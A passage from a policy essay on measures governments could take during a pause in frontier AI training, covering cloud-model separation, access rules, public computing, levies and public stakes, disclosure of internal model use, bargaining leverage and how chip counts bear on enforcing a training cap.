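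A lawsuit would be too slow for most pauses, but Congress can separate industries by statute. In 1933 it gave banks a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. In 1906 it forbade railways to carry most goods they had produced themselves, mainly to protect independent coal mines from unfair competition. In 1909 the Supreme Court read that law narrowly and let railways keep shares in coal companies. A law separating cloud providers from AI developers would need to cover shareholdings explicitly, since Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic.

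Google would have the strongest case against a law separating cloud businesses from AI model businesses. It designs its own chips and trains its models on them in its own data centers, so a split would raise its costs. The separated model business would also lose the profits that now fund it and might fail during a long pause, leaving customers with fewer suppliers. But during the pause, Google couldn't use this integration to train larger models. Separation could also help inspectors, because a cloud company that earned nothing from a model's success would have less reason to hide a forbidden training run.

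### Access to models and computing

A law can make a company deal with others on fair terms instead of splitting it up. The simplest rule would forbid the owner of a leading model from cutting off customers, or charging them more, because they compete with it. A similar rule for cloud firms would let rivals and universities rent chips at published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman support rules of this kind too.

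Congress could write the ban on cut-offs within months, and regulators could check compliance fairly easily. Setting fair prices would take longer, because officials would need to know the company's costs. Google's long dispute over sharing its search data suggests that any order requiring technical cooperation would take years to work.

The AT&T settlement of 1956 made the company license its existing patents, most of them for free. Economists later found that this led to more invention in other industries but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out. Access to the best AI model might likewise help hospitals and software firms build new products while leaving the model's owner dominant in its own market.

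Wider access would also make copying easier, because a rival could use a guaranteed account to collect a model's answers and train its own model on them (distillation). A criminal could try to use an account for attacks. Lawmakers could reduce both risks by letting the company verify its customers, though this would give the company an excuse to refuse competitors. Lawmakers would have less reason to hesitate about giving access to independent safety researchers, who could work inside the company's own systems. A pause is supposed to give these researchers time to study frontier models, and they would lose much of that time without access.

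### Publicly owned computing

A public data centre would give universities and small firms an alternative to the large cloud companies. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers computing time, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cloud. Britain's Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, took under two years from announcement to opening. So a government could not build much in six months, but it could rent chips immediately, perhaps cheaply if a halt left developers with more computing than they could use.

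At about $30,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, roughly half a year's levy on the two companies. Buildings and electricity would add a lot more. A public centre of this size would give researchers a serious alternative, but it would not match the companies, since Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026.

Much of the public money would go to Nvidia and its suppliers, which already have great power over infrastructure. The AI Now Institute also doubts that large-scale AI deserves public money, because the case for it usually rests on growth forecasts with little foundation. The greater danger is political, because a state that owned a huge data centre could use it for a secret project. An independent body would therefore have to run it, and inspectors would have to treat it like any other data centre.

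### Public reports on internal use

The least burdensome measure would require companies to disclose which frontier models they use internally, when they began using each one, and how much computing power it takes. Lawmakers and voters would then know if a company had a much better model than the ones it sold. Disclosure would weaken the company's political influence, which depends partly on knowing more than its regulators, and would make it harder to prepare a cyberattack or a coup in secret.

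Amodei has asked for part of this. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), he wants developers to assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to report serious incidents publicly. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Anthropic has begun these assessments. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state, but it doesn't require them to publish the summaries. Congress could pass a law within months requiring publication.

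Thieves and foreign spies would learn from the reports which companies had models worth stealing. To limit this risk, a company could publish only a model's existence and general abilities, and give the technical details to a regulator. A company that left a model out of its reports would be a harder problem, because outsiders would probably discover the omission only through evaluators or whistleblowers.

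### What fits into a pause

The table assumes that lawmakers start work the day the pause begins and that the president signs what they pass. If the president opposed these measures, most of the first column would be empty.

| Measure | Power it mainly reduces | Six months | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue levy | Markets, slightly | Law passed, first payments at best | Steady income | Steady income, partly at customers' expense |
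| Windfall tax | Markets, slightly | Definitions still in dispute | First payments, with lawsuits | Steady income if the definition survives |
| Public stake | Markets; infrastructure if it carries a veto | Only by agreement or purchase | Share tax in force, court case likely | Settled holding |
| Separation of clouds and models | Infrastructure, markets | None | Possible by statute, if courts don't suspend it | Complete, perhaps even by lawsuit |
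| Access rules | Markets; infrastructure for chips | Ban on cutting customers off | Published prices, access for researchers | Working system, but rivals still depend on the leader |
| Public computing | Infrastructure | Rented chips | One large centre | Several centres, with at least one replacement of old chips |
| Reports on internal use | Politics, force | First reports | Audited reports | Long public record |

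A six-month halt would leave time for little more than reports, a levy and a ban on cutting off customers. Governments would have to prepare anything more ambitious before the halt began. A ten-year halt would leave time for everything, but a leading company would have ten years to weaken each rule.

### Whether a halt gives governments their best chance to bargain

Companies concede more when they need permission. The Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that technology companies are promising to take fewer public subsidies and pay more to communities as towns turn against data centres. Trump has encouraged the towns to bargain, saying "Make them pay you".

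A halt should give a government much more leverage over an AI company than a town has, because the company can build its data centre in the next county but cannot legally train a larger model anywhere. Suppose a halt with no end date cuts Anthropic's value from $1.3 trillion to $650 billion, and permission to resume would restore it. If shareholders gave the public 10% of the company in return for that permission, their remaining stake would be worth $1.17 trillion, which is $520 billion more than they had during the halt. In theory they would accept any demand for less than half the company.

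That leverage depends on the terms of the halt. If the law ended the halt after six months regardless of what the companies did, they could simply wait. A leading company might also be willing to wait if a ban on research protected its lead and its old model kept earning money. Governments also come under more pressure from shareholders and from fear of foreign rivals as a halt continues. They would probably do best to set their conditions in the law that starts the halt, before the companies have time to organise against it.

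The main danger is that officials would end the pause in return for payment, even if doing so was still unsafe. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Washington had restricted those chips for national security reasons, and the payment did not make it any safer for China to have them. A government that accepted shares in AI companies for ending a pause could make the same mistake with a far more dangerous product.

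Courts may also limit such bargains. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not demand public access along a beach in exchange for a building permit, because the demand had too little to do with the reason for restricting the building. That case concerned land, but an AI company would surely cite it. Officials could easily connect inspections and reports on internal use to the dangers of training, but they would find it much harder to justify 10% public ownership of the company on those grounds.

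### Whether these demands would break the coalition behind a halt

A halt needs support from people who disagree about most other things. Overriding a veto would take dozens of Republican votes, and few Republicans would vote for public ownership of half the AI industry. Even Amodei's milder proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Companies that might tolerate a halt would fight it harder if they also had to give up shares.

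But some demands could attract supporters. Hill and Menke note that Altman, Trump, Sanders and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, have all proposed a public fund financed with AI companies' shares. A poll cited by Ramzanali found that 64% of voters in battleground states favour new taxes on AI and large technology companies, although respondents didn't have to give anything up to say so. The AI Now Institute points out that free-market and left-wing groups have both attacked tax breaks for data centres, and argues that campaigns should start from people's living costs. People worried about losing their jobs have little reason to care about a limit on training AI models, but might support a law that also paid for workers to retrain.

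The claim that extra demands would break the coalition therefore seems right about large public stakes and forced separation, but mostly wrong about reports and a modest levy. Lawmakers can lower the risk by putting the contested measures in separate bills. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a law that addresses voters' fears about AI. With separate bills, they could pass the halt without waiting for agreement on taxes. The halt should also contain a clause that keeps it in force if a court strikes down another part of the law.

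A treaty would further separate the pause from efforts to spread power. China has no obvious reason to care how the United States taxes Anthropic, so domestic taxes should not endanger an agreement on training. Access rules might endanger it if they gave foreign companies a right to use American models or chips.

### Wider access makes a halt harder to enforce

Inspectors want computing concentrated in a few places, which conflicts with spreading power over infrastructure among many owners. The number of chips an owner can safely keep without inspection equals the cap on training operations divided by the number of operations one chip can perform before the pause ends, so a longer pause lowers that number.

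If a pause capped training runs at 10²⁵ operations, and each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, an owner would need about 630 chips to complete a forbidden run in six months. A two-year run would need 160 chips, and a ten-year run about 30. Better training methods would lower all three numbers.

Suppose a government buys 100,000 chips and gives 100 each to a thousand universities. A university working alone would need a little over three years to finish a forbidden training run, which is too long for a two-year pause but not for a ten-year one. During a ten-year pause, inspectors would therefore have a thousand new sites to watch. If the government instead kept the chips in one building and rented them out, inspectors would have a single site to watch, but all the universities would depend on its operator.

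One compromise is to let many owners share a building. In 1996 Congress made local telephone companies let competitors install their own equipment in telephone exchanges. A similar rule could let universities and rival developers own chips inside large inspected data centres, run by a neutral operator that could not read their work and could not turn them away without cause. Slow connections between the tenants' chips would stop them from training a frontier model together. Inspectors would still have to deal with more owners, and with more small jobs that someone could use to hide a large one.

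Publishing the weights of the best existing model would break its owner's market power faster than any other measure, since every company with chips could sell access to it. But nobody could take the weights back, and inspectors could not find every copy. The draft treaty leaves sixteen H100s unmonitored, and anyone with that many could exceed its limit on retraining old models in about 72 days. Giving others access through the owner's servers would spread less power, but officials could still withdraw that access if the model turned out to be dangerous.
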